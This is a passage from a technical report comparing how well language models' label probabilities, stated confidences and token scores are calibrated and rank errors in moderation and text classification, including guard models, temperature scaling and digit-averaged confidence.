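Suppose a model flags two posts with log-odds of 8 and 3. The label scores are 0.9997 and 0.95, and the model states a confidence of 8 out of 10 for both. If about three quarters of such flags are right, 0.8 is a fair estimate and both label scores are far too high. But only the label scores help a person decide which post to check first. A scale from 1 to 10 produces many ties like this, especially when there are two options, because a confidence below 0.5 would mean the model should have picked the other one.

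OLMo-2-7B is the extreme case, as its stated confidence has the lowest ECE in the table (0.040) but an AURC of 0.305. The model is wrong on 32.2% of the items, so ranking them at random would give an AURC of about 0.322. Its stated confidence is nearly useless for choosing which decisions to check, much like a classifier that gives every message the same well-calibrated probability.

The label score's advantage in ranking is small for some of the other models. The AURC of stated confidence lies clearly outside the label score's 95% interval only for Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo-2-7B. The label score ranks better in all six models, but they all judged the same items, so this is weaker evidence than six independent tests would be.

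Even the better ranking helps some models much more than others. If people review the half of the items with the lowest label scores, Qwen2.5-32B's error rate on the other half is 4.4%, compared with 13.6% on all items. OLMo-2-7B's error rate on the other half is still 24.7%.

Hu also tried agreement among five sampled answers, which had ranked answers better than stated confidence did in Xiong and colleagues' tests. In Hu's tests, agreement had a higher (worse) AURC than stated confidence for five models and almost the same AURC for OLMo-2-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B it was 0.190, hardly better than the 0.205 expected from a random order. The extreme label scores probably explain this. If a model gives one letter a probability of 0.99, all five samples give that letter about 95% of the time, so most items tie at full agreement.

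### When false alarms must be rare

Ties are the biggest problem when a moderator may flag very little safe text. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measured how much unsafe text a classifier catches when it may flag at most 1% of safe text. The study used nine safety datasets and took both scores from QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with the same prompts. Stated confidence ran from 0 to 100.

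With reasoning switched off, label scores caught 30.6% of the unsafe text and stated confidence caught 10.0%. Stated confidence caught none on five of the nine datasets, including a set of replies to XSTest prompts where label scores caught 94.9%.

The two scores nevertheless ranked the texts in a similar order, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. Chegini and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarseness of the stated confidences. Suppose the limit allows ten of 1,000 safe texts to be flagged, and the model calls 30 of them unsafe with a confidence of 100. Even the strictest threshold flags all 30, so the only way to stay within the limit is to flag nothing. The label scores of those 30 texts may range from 0.99 to 0.9999, so a threshold within that range can flag some of them and not others.

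### Temperature scaling, and a fair comparison

The uncorrected label scores look worse under log loss than under ECE. Their log loss ranged from 0.730 for OLMo-2-7B to 2.441 for Qwen2.5-7B. All six models did worse than always giving a probability of 0.5, which has a log loss of 0.693. The losses are high because log loss heavily penalizes wrong decisions made with near certainty.

Hu corrected the label scores with temperature scaling, fitting the temperature on a random half of the items and testing on the other half. Hu repeated this 20 times. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

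| Model | Temperature | ECE, label score before / after | ECE, stated confidence, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5.9 | 0.125 / 0.038 | 0.088 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.2 | 0.169 / 0.037 | 0.105 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1 | 0.194 / 0.051 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.7 | 0.198 / 0.035 | 0.166 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.7 | 0.125 / 0.048 | 0.040 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.0 | 0.368 / 0.118 | 0.189 |

The corrected label score has a lower ECE than the uncorrected stated confidence for five of the six models. For OLMo-2-7B, the two ECEs are too close to tell which is lower, because the corrected ECE typically varied by 0.012 between random splits.

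This comparison favours the label score because Hu used about 700 labelled items to correct it and none to correct the stated numbers. A fair test would fit a correction to both scores on the same items. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), isotonic regression reduced the ECE of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. The corrected token probabilities in the same study had ECEs of 0.03–0.11, so changing which scores are corrected, and how, can reverse the result.

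A score with only ten values can easily reach a low ECE after isotonic regression, which does little more than replace each value with the share of correct answers among the items that received it. If most of these shares are similar, the corrected score is calibrated but nearly the same for every item. The Brier score or log loss would therefore be more informative than ECE for comparing the two scores after correction.

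Correction would probably not remove the label score's advantage in ranking. Platt scaling keeps the order of the answers as long as it multiplies the log-odds by a positive number. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) corrected stated confidence this way, and the multiplier was positive for all 22 pairs of model and task. Isotonic regression can add ties but can't reverse the order of two answers.

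Hu has published both scores for every item, so anyone can run the fair test without rerunning the models. They would only have to lower each stated score of 10 slightly before using temperature or Platt scaling, because a 10 means a probability of 1, which has infinite log-odds.

### Opposite errors behind one ECE

Llama-3.1-8B misses only 8% of the harmful items but flags 85% of the benign ones. The ECE of its label score is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign items, and the overall figure of 0.368 is far from both. OLMo-2-7B errs in the other direction, missing 54% of the harmful items but flagging only 10% of the benign ones. Its ECE is 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign items.

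The ECE of 0.030 is not much of an achievement, although Hu calls the model "near-perfectly calibrated on harmful items". A model that flagged every text with full confidence would have an ECE of 0 on the harmful items and 1 on the benign ones. An ECE of 0 in both groups is also the wrong target, because a perfectly calibrated classifier would not reach it. If it flags 100 posts with a confidence of 0.8, 80 are harmful and 20 benign. It is right on all the harmful posts and wrong on all the benign ones, so its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.2 in the first group and 0.8 in the second. The split by group does show which way a model errs.

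A moderator sees the model's decision but doesn't know in advance which posts are harmful, so it is more useful to know how often the model is right when it flags a post and how often it is right when it doesn't. Hu's error rates imply that, with equal numbers of harmful and benign items, about 52% of Llama-3.1-8B's flags and about 66% of its decisions not to flag are correct. For OLMo-2-7B, the figures are about 82% and 63%.

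A single temperature can't lower a model's confidence in its flags while raising its confidence in its other decisions. This is probably one reason Llama-3.1-8B still had an ECE of 0.118 after the correction, more than twice that of any other model. Platt scaling, which can correct a bias towards one label, might do better.

The corrected probabilities also depend on the benchmark's even split between harmful and benign items, which limits their use elsewhere. Qwen2.5-32B flags 91% of the harmful items and 19% of the benign ones, so 83% of its flags are correct when half the items are harmful. If only 5% of the posts on a website are harmful and the error rates stay the same, 21% of its flags are correct. A temperature fitted on Safety-Flag would leave the model badly overconfident on that website. A website needs to fit the correction on a sample of its own posts that keeps the usual proportion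 of harmful ones.

Part of the bias comes from the letters. Hu swapped them for four models and three of the collections, so that (B) meant flagging the text. Llama-3.1-8B's false alarms on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On Ethics, OLMo-2-7B missed 2% of the wrong actions instead of 80%, but its false alarms rose from 3% to 73%. In these cases the label score reflects a preference for a letter or its position as well as a judgement about the text. Averaging over both orders might help, as it did for the exam questions in Luo and colleagues' tests, but Hu measured ECE only with the original order.

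### Models built for moderation

Many companies use guards, which are models trained to check what users send to a chat model and what it replies. A guard assigns one of two fixed labels, such as "safe" or "unsafe", so it is a label-restricted classifier.

Hu tested four guard models on the same items as the general models, but left out Ethics because guard models aren't meant to judge everyday morals. The ECE and AURC in this table are calculated from label scores.

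| | ECE | AURC | Harmful items missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 7B | 0.076 | 0.083 | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.092 | 0.069 | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.155 | 0.094 | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.178 | 0.174 | 50.2% | 3.8% |
| Six general models, average | 0.205 | 0.140 | 18.2% | 32.9% |

All four guards have a lower ECE than the average for the general models, but Llama-3.1-8B raises that average considerably. Without it, the average is about 0.17, slightly below ShieldGemma's 0.178. Qwen2.5-32B averages about 0.14 on these six collections, which is better than both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. The two best-calibrated guards, WildGuard and Aegis, were trained on data that overlaps with the collections of the same names. Without such overlaps, the guards' average ECE is 0.13.

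Training for moderation therefore seems to help somewhat, but it doesn't make a guard's probabilities reliable. Fitting a temperature to ordinary chat models helped more, after which five of the six had an ECE of about 0.05 or less. Hu did not report temperature-corrected figures for the guards.

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and broader study, found higher calibration errors. It tested nine guards on twelve benchmarks, also with label scores. Six of the guards could classify users' messages, and their average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the original Llama Guard. On chat models' replies, the range for all nine was 11.4% to 28.0%. Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 10% as poor. Most of the guards were overconfident, and most of their probabilities were above 90%.

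The choice of tests partly explains the differences between guards. Two of the seven sets of user messages contain only harmful requests, so a guard that calls everything unsafe with full confidence has an ECE of 0 on them. The original Llama Guard missed many of these requests and had an ECE of 68.1% on one of the sets. Without these two sets, the six averages range from 15.5% to 20.7%, and a version of Aegis, rather than WildGuard, has the lowest.

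Liu and colleagues' results for one correction, contextual calibration, show how misleading all-harmful test sets can be. The method needs no labelled examples. It measures the probability a guard gives each label when the message is blank, then divides the guard's probabilities for real messages by those values. For WildGuard, this reduced the ECE to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two all-harmful sets but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation data, where most messages are harmless. The correction had apparently pushed the guard towards labelling nearly everything unsafe.

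Temperature scaling also helped the guards much less than it helped Hu's general models. Liu and colleagues fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest and applied it to all the other sets. For users' messages, the average ECE fell by 2.2 percentage points for the original Llama Guard and changed by less than one point for the other five. For replies, it fell for eight guards but rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated. Fitting on data from the same source as the test data gave better results, which is consistent with Hu's large improvements. Liu and colleagues also found that guards are generally less well calibrated on messages designed to be misclassified.

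*Calibrated Deferral Routing for Cost-Efficient Guardrails* (ICML 2026) covers ten benchmarks and 18 guards from four families. The guards' uncorrected ECEs ranged from 6% to 28%. Recalibration with temperature scaling, Platt scaling or isotonic regression brought the ECE below 2.5% in most cases.

The study used the corrected probabilities to save money in a cascade, where a small guard checks every text and passes the uncertain ones to a larger guard that costs more to run. A cascade from a guard with 2 billion parameters to one with 8 billion came within one percentage point of the larger guard's accuracy and cost 55% less. The order of the small guard's scores is enough to select which texts to pass on. With calibrated scores, an operator can set the threshold by the risk of error and use the same threshold for guards whose raw scores mean different things.

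Newer guards aren't necessarily better calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 9.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B on seven benchmarks and 12.7% for its successor, Llama Guard 4 12B. Their log losses differ far more, at 0.47 and 1.69 respectively, which suggests that Llama Guard 4 makes some of its errors with almost complete certainty. ECE hardly penalises such errors. It also depends heavily on the tests used, since Llama Guard 3's average ECE was 15.5% in Safety-Flag and 16.1% on users' messages in Liu and colleagues' study.

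### Guards that reason first

Some guards write out their reasoning before they give a label, which tends to make them more accurate but makes their label scores worse. Chegini and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a guard. With a limit of 1% false alarms, it caught 40.0% of the unsafe text without reasoning and 13.8% with it. They also stopped models partway through their reasoning and read the label's probability at that point. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on. This fits what Yaldiz and colleagues found, that a label's probability after reasoning mostly reflects which label the reasoning points to.

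When QwQ-32B reasoned before answering, the share of unsafe text caught using its stated confidence rose from 10.0% to 15.5%, while the share caught using label scores fell from 30.6% to 16.8%. Most of the label score's advantage in ranking therefore disappeared.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found the same problem in guards that judge images as well as text. A guard that gives only a label had an ECE of 4.3%, which scaling with a single temperature lowered to 1.5%. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1. That left almost no room to adjust the threshold, and the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall when false alarms were limited to 1%.

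## Sentiment, product and topic labels and the few numbers chat models state

Safety-Flag's scale from 1 to 10 makes ties between stated confidences unavoidable. A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer distinctions, but chat models use very few of its values. Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the drawbacks of this in four ordinary classification tasks. They also found that using so few values distorts a common way of comparing confidence scores.

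### Four tasks and two models

Two of the tasks use film reviews. In SST-2, the model labels 872 texts as positive or negative, and in SST-5 it sorts 2,210 texts into five grades from very negative to very positive. Another task uses 8,604 pairs of an Amazon search query and a product, and the model decides whether the product is an exact match, a substitute, a complement or irrelevant. The last has 6,000 question titles from Yahoo Answers, each belonging to one of ten topics.

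Merdjanovska and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-32B and the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one prompt, they asked for a label and a stated confidence from 0 to 100. In a separate prompt, they asked for the label alone and used the probability of its token as another score, averaging the log-probabilities when a label had several tokens. They did not divide this probability by the total for all the allowed labels, so it is a token score rather than a label score.

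| Qwen3-32B, average over four tasks | ECE | AUROC | Cost relative to the label alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.235 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses requested | 0.202 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Stated confidence, average of four replies | 0.238 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Token score | 0.283 | 0.623 | 1.0 |
| Agreement among four replies | 0.296 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | 0.223 | 0.482 | 1.0 |

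Stated confidence does better than the token score on both measures here, whereas in Hu's moderation tests the label score ranked decisions better. Normalising the token score would probably not have improved its ECE, because dividing a one-token label's score by the total across all labels can only raise it, and these scores are almost certainly too high already.

The random numbers have a lower ECE than most of the real scores because they average 0.5 and so can't be badly overconfident. But their ECE of 0.223 still looks too low. Confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unrelated to whether the answer is right would differ from the accuracy by at least 0.25 on average, whatever the accuracy is. The study may therefore not have calculated ECE in the usual way, and small differences between its ECEs mean little.

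Claude's stated confidence was somewhat better, with an ECE of 0.184 and an AUROC of 0.691. Asking Claude for its two best guesses, each with a probability, lowered the ECE to 0.131 and raised the AUROC to 0.710. The same prompt improved both measures for Qwen, and it takes much less compute than collecting four replies.

When Qwen reasoned before answering, the AUROC fell to 0.529 (close to chance) for its token score but stayed at 0.659 for its stated confidence. This agrees with what Yaldiz and colleagues found about label probabilities after reasoning.

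### Eight numbers for 872 reviews

Qwen stated eight different confidences on SST-2 (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98), and it stated 95 more than half the time. Across the four tasks, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen's stated confidences and 96% of Claude's. Changing the scale to 0–9 raised both figures to 99%.

Because the model states so few confidence values, a company has few thresholds to choose from. Suppose it wants at least 98% accuracy on the reviews that the model handles alone, and has staff check the least confident answers. If staff check 23.6% of the answers, the rest are 97.9% accurate. The next possible threshold raises the share checked to 39.7% and the accuracy of the rest to 98.7%, because all the answers in between have the same confidence.

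By these figures, about 14 of the roughly 665 answers that remain at the lower threshold are wrong. Removing one of them would bring the accuracy to 98%. Instead, the company has to send its staff another 140 reviews, about 133 of which the model had labelled correctly.

### How straight lines reverse a ranking

Researchers often compare confidence scores using an accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers against the share rejected. If the scores are useful, the curve rises as the least confident answers are removed. The area under the curve, called AUARC, is higher for better scores. Accuracy is undefined once every answer has been rejected, so by convention the curve ends at 1.

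A score with few distinct values gives only a few points on this graph, and the area depends on how they are connected. Classifier C from the start of this report gets 80 of 100 messages right and always gives a confidence of 0.8. Its graph has two points, an accuracy of 0.8 with nothing rejected and an accuracy of 1 with everything rejected. The area under a straight line between them is 0.90, but no threshold on C's confidence can give an accuracy between 0.8 and 1. If the curve instead stays flat at 0.8 until everything is rejected, the area is 0.80.

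Classifier B gives half its messages 0.9 and the other half 0.7, so its curve has one more point, an accuracy of 0.9 after the 50 less confident answers are rejected. If straight lines join the points, B and C both have an area of 0.90, even though only B's confidence helps to find errors. With steps, B gets 0.85 and C gets 0.80.

Steps are the better choice, but they slightly understate B's performance. A desk that can check only 25 messages could pick them at random from the 50 with a confidence of 0.7, and it would catch some errors. Counting ties this way gives B an area of 0.87 and leaves C at 0.80. The straight line is most misleading at the end of the graph, where it adds area for a rise to an accuracy of 1 that is set only by convention.

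Merdjanovska and colleagues calculated the area both ways for the same Qwen scores.

| AUARC, Qwen3-32B | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four replies | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses requested | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence, average of four replies | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token score | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among replies falls from first place to last, and it does the same for Claude. With only four replies, agreement can take few values, so most answers tie with many others. The token score rarely has ties, so its area stays the same.

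The problem may affect other published comparisons. Merdjanovska and colleagues inspected the code of several earlier studies and found that researchers commonly calculate AUARC with a general-purpose function that draws straight lines. AUROC doesn't have this problem because it counts a tie as half.

Whether the token score or a single stated confidence does better also depends on the measure. Stated confidence has the higher AUROC, but the token score has the higher AUARC when it is computed with steps (0.723 against 0.713). Steps penalise ties more heavily than AUROC does, and AUARC also depends on accuracy, which may differ between the two prompts. The penalty for ties is reasonable for a company that needs to set a precise threshold.

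### Averaging over the digits

A model that writes "95" usually gave some probability to other digits as well. Merdjanovska and colleagues propose a hybrid score that uses these probabilities instead of taking the written number at face value:

```
confidence = sum over d of 10 × d × P(tens digit is d)
           + sum over d of d × P(units digit is d)
```

Suppose the model writes 95. For the tens digit, it gives 9 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4. For the units digit, it gives 5 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3. The tens contribute 90 × 0.6 + 80 × 0.4 = 86, and the units contribute 5 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 3.5. The hybrid confidence is the sum, 89.5.

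Another answer with a written confidence of 95 might have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the tens digits, which would give 92.5, so the two answers would no longer tie. The number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630 on SST-2, and it rose from 11 to 2,227 on the Amazon products. A company could now reach 98% accuracy on SST-2 by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

The formula wrongly treats the two digits as independent. The model computes the probabilities for the units digit after it has written the 9, and they might be different after an 8. If the units digit after an 8 would be 0 in 80% of cases and 5 in the other 20%, the correct average in the example is 0.6 × 93.5 + 0.4 × 81 = 88.5. Finding the units probabilities after each possible tens digit would take another run of the model for each one. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the error because the tens digit matters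 far more. In the example, the error can't exceed 3.6 points, since the units digit can change by at most 9 and the tens digits other than 9 have a total probability of only 0.4.

A stated confidence of 100 could cause a larger error, because the formula as printed counts its first digit, 1, as 10. A model inclined to write 100 would therefore get a lower score than one inclined to write 95. Qwen never stated 100 on SST-2, but models that often do would need a different formula.

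On average over the four tasks, the hybrid has an AUARC of 0.736 with steps, compared with 0.713 for the written number. This is about as good as averaging the stated confidences of four replies, but needs one reply instead of four. AUROC improves only from 0.661 to 0.670, and ECE hardly changes (0.234 against 0.235). The hybrid therefore mostly separates answers that had the same written number, and does little to reduce overconfidence. Anyone who wants to use the numbers as probabilities still has to recalibrate them.

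### Which companies still provide token probabilities

The hybrid requires the probabilities of digits the model did not write, and label scores require the probabilities of labels it did not choose. Anyone who runs an open model can read both from the logits, but users of the leading commercial chat models usually can't.

OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists log-probabilities among the features that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not support. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, still includes the option but notes that support differs between models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, older models that researchers have often used to obtain log-probabilities, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, as is GPT-4.1 mini, from which Hu obtained label scores.

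Support for log-probabilities is patchy in the models between these. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a discussion on OpenAI's developer forum, a user found that GPT-5.1 returned the log-probabilities of several alternative tokens. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's log-probability but gave an error when the user asked for two or more alternatives. Another user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but not from GPT-5.4 mini. The chosen token's probability is enough to compute a token score, but not a label score or the hybrid.

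Anthropic does not return token probabilities to developers who use Claude through OpenAI's SDK. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists requests for them as "ignored" and the reply field for them as "always empty". Merdjanovska and colleagues could not get them for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service either, so they have no token score for that model.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's Vertex AI service in July 2025, but Google later withdrew them from newer models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum why those two models returned none when Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. It did not mention Gemini 4.

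OpenAI sells probabilities through a separate service, the Decisions API, released in October 2026. A developer supplies a question and the allowed answers, and a version of GPT-6 Luna answers without writing free text. According to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the API can estimate the probability that a condition is true, choose one of several options, or rate something on an ordered scale. This makes it a typed decision model. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, calls it "Jev-style" after the commercial classifier Jev.

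In Willison's example, the question is whether a photograph of two pelicans contains any mammals, and the service returns a probability of 0.0. The answer is right, but temperature scaling can't correct an exact zero or a stated confidence of 100.

### Asking for a probability for every label

A chat model can also state a probability for each label, which doesn't require access to token probabilities. *Calibrating Verbalized Probabilities for Large Language Models* (Wang, Szarvas and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Claude 2, Claude 3 Sonnet and the open model Mixtral 8x7B. The models classified film reviews into two categories, short texts into six emotions, and voice assistant commands into 60 intentions.

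The prompt asks the model to choose a label, consider its confidence, and then write only the list of probabilities, which should add up to 1. For a text about feeling sad, one reply gave sadness 0.8, surprise 0 and the other four emotions 0.05 each, which is a correct total. The two Claude models' probabilities added up to 1 more than 95% of the time on reviews and emotions, but less often with 60 labels. Mixtral's did so in 75% of its replies on reviews and 58% on voice commands. Dividing each number by the total corrects the sum, but not whatever problem caused the error.

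| ECE, before / after temperature scaling | Reviews, 2 labels | Emotions, 6 labels | Commands, 60 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.037 / 0.031 | 0.071 / 0.033 | 0.145 / 0.072 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.052 / 0.010 | 0.078 / 0.039 | 0.111 / 0.078 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.034 / 0.018 | 0.169 / 0.049 | 0.153 / 0.100 |

The uncorrected figures are surprisingly good for models from 2023 and early 2024. On emotions, the Claude models were right only about 55% of the time, so an ECE below 0.08 means they often stated fairly low probabilities. Having to give numbers to the other labels may have made them less confident in their first choice. The benefit of asking for two guesses in the study by Merdjanovska and colleagues also suggests this. But neither Claude 2 nor Claude 3 Sonnet also rated these texts with a single number, so the two methods can't be compared directly to test this explanation.

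Correcting these stated probabilities takes care because the usual software for temperature scaling expects logits and ends with a softmax. A softmax flattens probabilities because they differ by at most 1, while logits can differ by any amount. If a model states 1 and 0 for two labels, the softmax turns them into 0.73 and 0.27. With 60 labels, a stated probability of 1 becomes 0.04.

Wang and colleagues propose taking the logarithm of each stated probability before applying a softmax. Suppose a model gives billing 0.90, account 0.08 and technical 0.02. A softmax applied directly to these numbers gives 0.54, 0.24 and 0.22. Applied to their logarithms, it returns the original probabilities, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10. The fitted temperature then has its usual meaning, with values above 1 indicating overconfidence and values below 1 underconfidence. It was 0.64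 for Claude 3 Sonnet on film reviews, so the model had been underconfident.

The direct method nevertheless did better in most of their own tests, because fitting a temperature can undo much of the flattening.

| Average over three tasks | ECE, logarithms / direct | Log loss, logarithms / direct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 0.045 / 0.033 | 1.326 / 1.031 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.041 / 0.026 | 1.418 / 0.893 |
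| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.056 / 0.059 | 1.572 / 1.102 |

Wang and colleagues still call the direct method incorrect because its fitted temperatures fall far below 1 even for overconfident models. That is a good reason not to interpret the temperature. The corrected probabilities should be judged by how well they match new data, so the low temperatures are a weak reason to reject them.

Stated zeros probably explain much of the difference. A model that sorts a command into one of 60 intentions gives most of them a probability of exactly 0. The logarithm of 0 is infinite, so Wang and colleagues add a billionth to every probability. If one of those labels is correct, the log loss is about 21 before scaling. The direct method never gives a label so small a probability. At the temperatures fitted for the 60 intentions, about 0.17, a label with a stated 0 still gets roughly 1/360 of the probability of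 a label with a stated 1. Replacing each zero with a more plausible small number, such as 0.001, might give the logarithm method the same advantage.

Even when the models stated full distributions, they mostly used multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1 unless instructed otherwise. Asking Claude 3 Sonnet for two decimals on the film reviews gave a finer choice of thresholds, but the ECE after correction rose from 0.010 to 0.018. For at least two reviews, asking for another decimal also reversed the label, changing the stated probability of a positive review from 0.9 to 0.15.

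## Emotion and toxicity labels and the effect of discarding other words

A label score ignores every word outside the label set, and when the labels are emotions, those words can have most of the probability. Suppose the only labels for a comment are "joy" and "sadness", and a model gives "joy" a probability of 0.06, "sadness" 0.01, and most of the remaining 0.93 to words such as "thrilled". The label score for "joy" is then 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.01), or about 0.86. The score would be the same if the remaining probability had gone to "furious", which fits neither label, or to "The", which is not evidence about the comment.

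In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) call this loss of information "renormalization bias" and consider it a primary source of overconfidence in label scores. They tested a remedy on emotion and toxicity labels.

### Pooling related words

The remedy counts related words towards a label. It takes the model's 50 most likely next tokens and compares each one with each label by the cosine similarity of their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens in the model's output layer).

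```
weight(v, l) = max(0, similarity(v, l) − 0.8)
pooled score(l) = sum over tokens v of p(v) × weight(v, l),
                  divided by the total of these sums over all labels
```

The word "joy" has a similarity of 1 with itself, so its weight for the label joy is 0.2. If "thrilled" has a similarity of 0.9 with "joy", its weight is 0.1. With probabilities of 0.06 for "joy", 0.80 for "thrilled" and 0.01 for "sadness", the sum for joy is 0.06 × 0.2 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.092, and the sum for sadness is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The pooled score for joy is 0.092 / (0.092 + 0.002) ≈ 0.98.

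Pooling makes the model more confident here because the discarded word supported joy more strongly than the two labels did. For a bittersweet comment, the model might give 0.40 to "thrilled" and 0.40 to "heartbroken". If "heartbroken" is as close to "sadness" as "thrilled" is to "joy", the pooled score for joy is 0.55. Discarding related words therefore inflates a label score only when those words favour the top label less than the labels do.

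Badhe and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen-3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), on GoEmotions and Civil Comments. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels. Civil Comments contains online comments whose toxicity several people rated, and the study used a subset on which the raters disagreed. For Qwen, pooling lowered the ECE from 0.574 to 0.069 on GoEmotions and from 0.482 to 0.108 on Civil Comments. For Phi, pooling lowered the ECE from 0.395 to 0.092 on Civil Comments. Phi's pooled scores on GoEmotions had an ECE of 0.065.

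| Label score / pooled score | Brier score | AUROC | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GoEmotions | 0.842 / 0.591 | 0.712 / 0.763 | 0.229 / 0.267 |
| Qwen, Civil Comments | 0.571 / 0.517 | 0.784 / 0.882 | 0.412 / 0.451 |
| Phi, GoEmotions | 0.795 / 0.588 | 0.744 / 0.756 | 0.236 / 0.253 |
| Phi, Civil Comments | 0.542 / 0.498 | 0.812 / 0.835 | 0.421 / 0.451 |

Macro-F1 measures how well the chosen labels match the correct ones, weighting each label equally, and its best value is 1. AUROC in this study appears to measure how well the scores separate the labels from one another, rather than how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

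The Brier scores on Civil Comments are less impressive than the ECEs. If the models chose between two labels, as the published examples suggest, always giving each label 0.5 would yield a Brier score of 0.25 or 0.5, depending on whether the squared error is counted for one label or summed over both. The pooled scores had Brier scores of 0.517 and 0.498.

### Better evidence or only softer scores

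Pooling could lower the ECE just by making extreme scores less extreme. Temperature scaling does the same, but Badhe and colleagues compared pooling only with uncorrected label scores. In Hu's moderation tests, scaling with a single temperature reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Pooling reduced it by a factor of 4.3 to 8.3 in the three comparisons above, so much of the improvement could come from making the scores less extreme.

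The formula can soften a score even when no probability was lost to discarded words. Opposites such as "joy" and "sadness" occur in similar sentences, so their embeddings may be close. Suppose their similarity is 0.9, and the model gives "joy" a probability of 0.98 and "sadness" 0.02. Each label's probability also counts at half weight towards the other label, so joy's score falls from 0.98 to 0.66.

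The study's threshold test also suggests that related words are only part of the explanation. At a threshold of 0.95, hardly any token should count except the label and variants such as "Joy", so the ECE should be close to that of ordinary label scores, which was 0.395 or more in the main tests. But it was only 0.18 to 0.20, compared with about 0.11 at a threshold of 0.8. The comparison is uncertain because the study doesn't name the model or dataset for the threshold test. It also mentions no separate data for choosing the threshold of 0.8, so the main results may be somewhat too favorable.

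Softening can't explain the whole effect, though. A temperature never changes the chosen label, yet macro-F1 rose in all four cases. With two labels, a temperature can't change the AUROC either, and Qwen's rose by almost 0.1 on Civil Comments. Some of the related words evidently carried useful information.

Badhe and colleagues give 20 example comments that show both effects. In 16 of them, pooling moved the toxicity score closer to 0.5 without crossing it, as a temperature above 1 would. Two other scores crossed 0.5, and two moved further from it. One of the scores that crossed fell from 0.664 to 0.452, where the human rating was 0.400. No single temperature could produce both the fall of one score from 0.906 to 0.661 and the fall of another from 0.938 to 0.879.

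Averaging the log-probabilities of a label's tokens has a similar softening effect. If every label has three tokens, dividing each total by 3 is the same as using a temperature of 3. Cook and Song averaged only the tokens at which labels diverge. Across nine open models and five datasets, the mean ECE fell from 0.223 to 0.185, while the mean AUROC (here for separating right from wrong answers) fell slightly, from 0.764 to 0.754.

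### How much probability the labels leave out

In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) used open chat models as classifiers by listing the options with letters, telling the model to choose one letter, and reading the letters' probabilities. Such a prompt should leave little probability for other words, but the Gemma models were still particularly overconfident, which suggests that discarding other words is not the main cause of overconfidence. The researchers corrected the overconfidence with temperature scaling.

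This suggests that discarding other words is not the only cause of overconfidence, which fits the earlier finding that chat training concentrates the probabilities. Discarding other words could still matter more for emotion labels than for letter labels. Settling this would require knowing how much probability the labels received, which Badhe and colleagues don't report.

The underlying problem predates chat models. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option. "Puddle" can then score higher than "whirlpool bath", even though most of the probability went to a word for the right idea. Unlike in Badhe and colleagues' account, the main harm here is that the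 model chooses the wrong option, because the right one's probability is too low.

Holtzman and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability after a neutral text:

```
score(option) = p(option | question) / p(option | neutral text)
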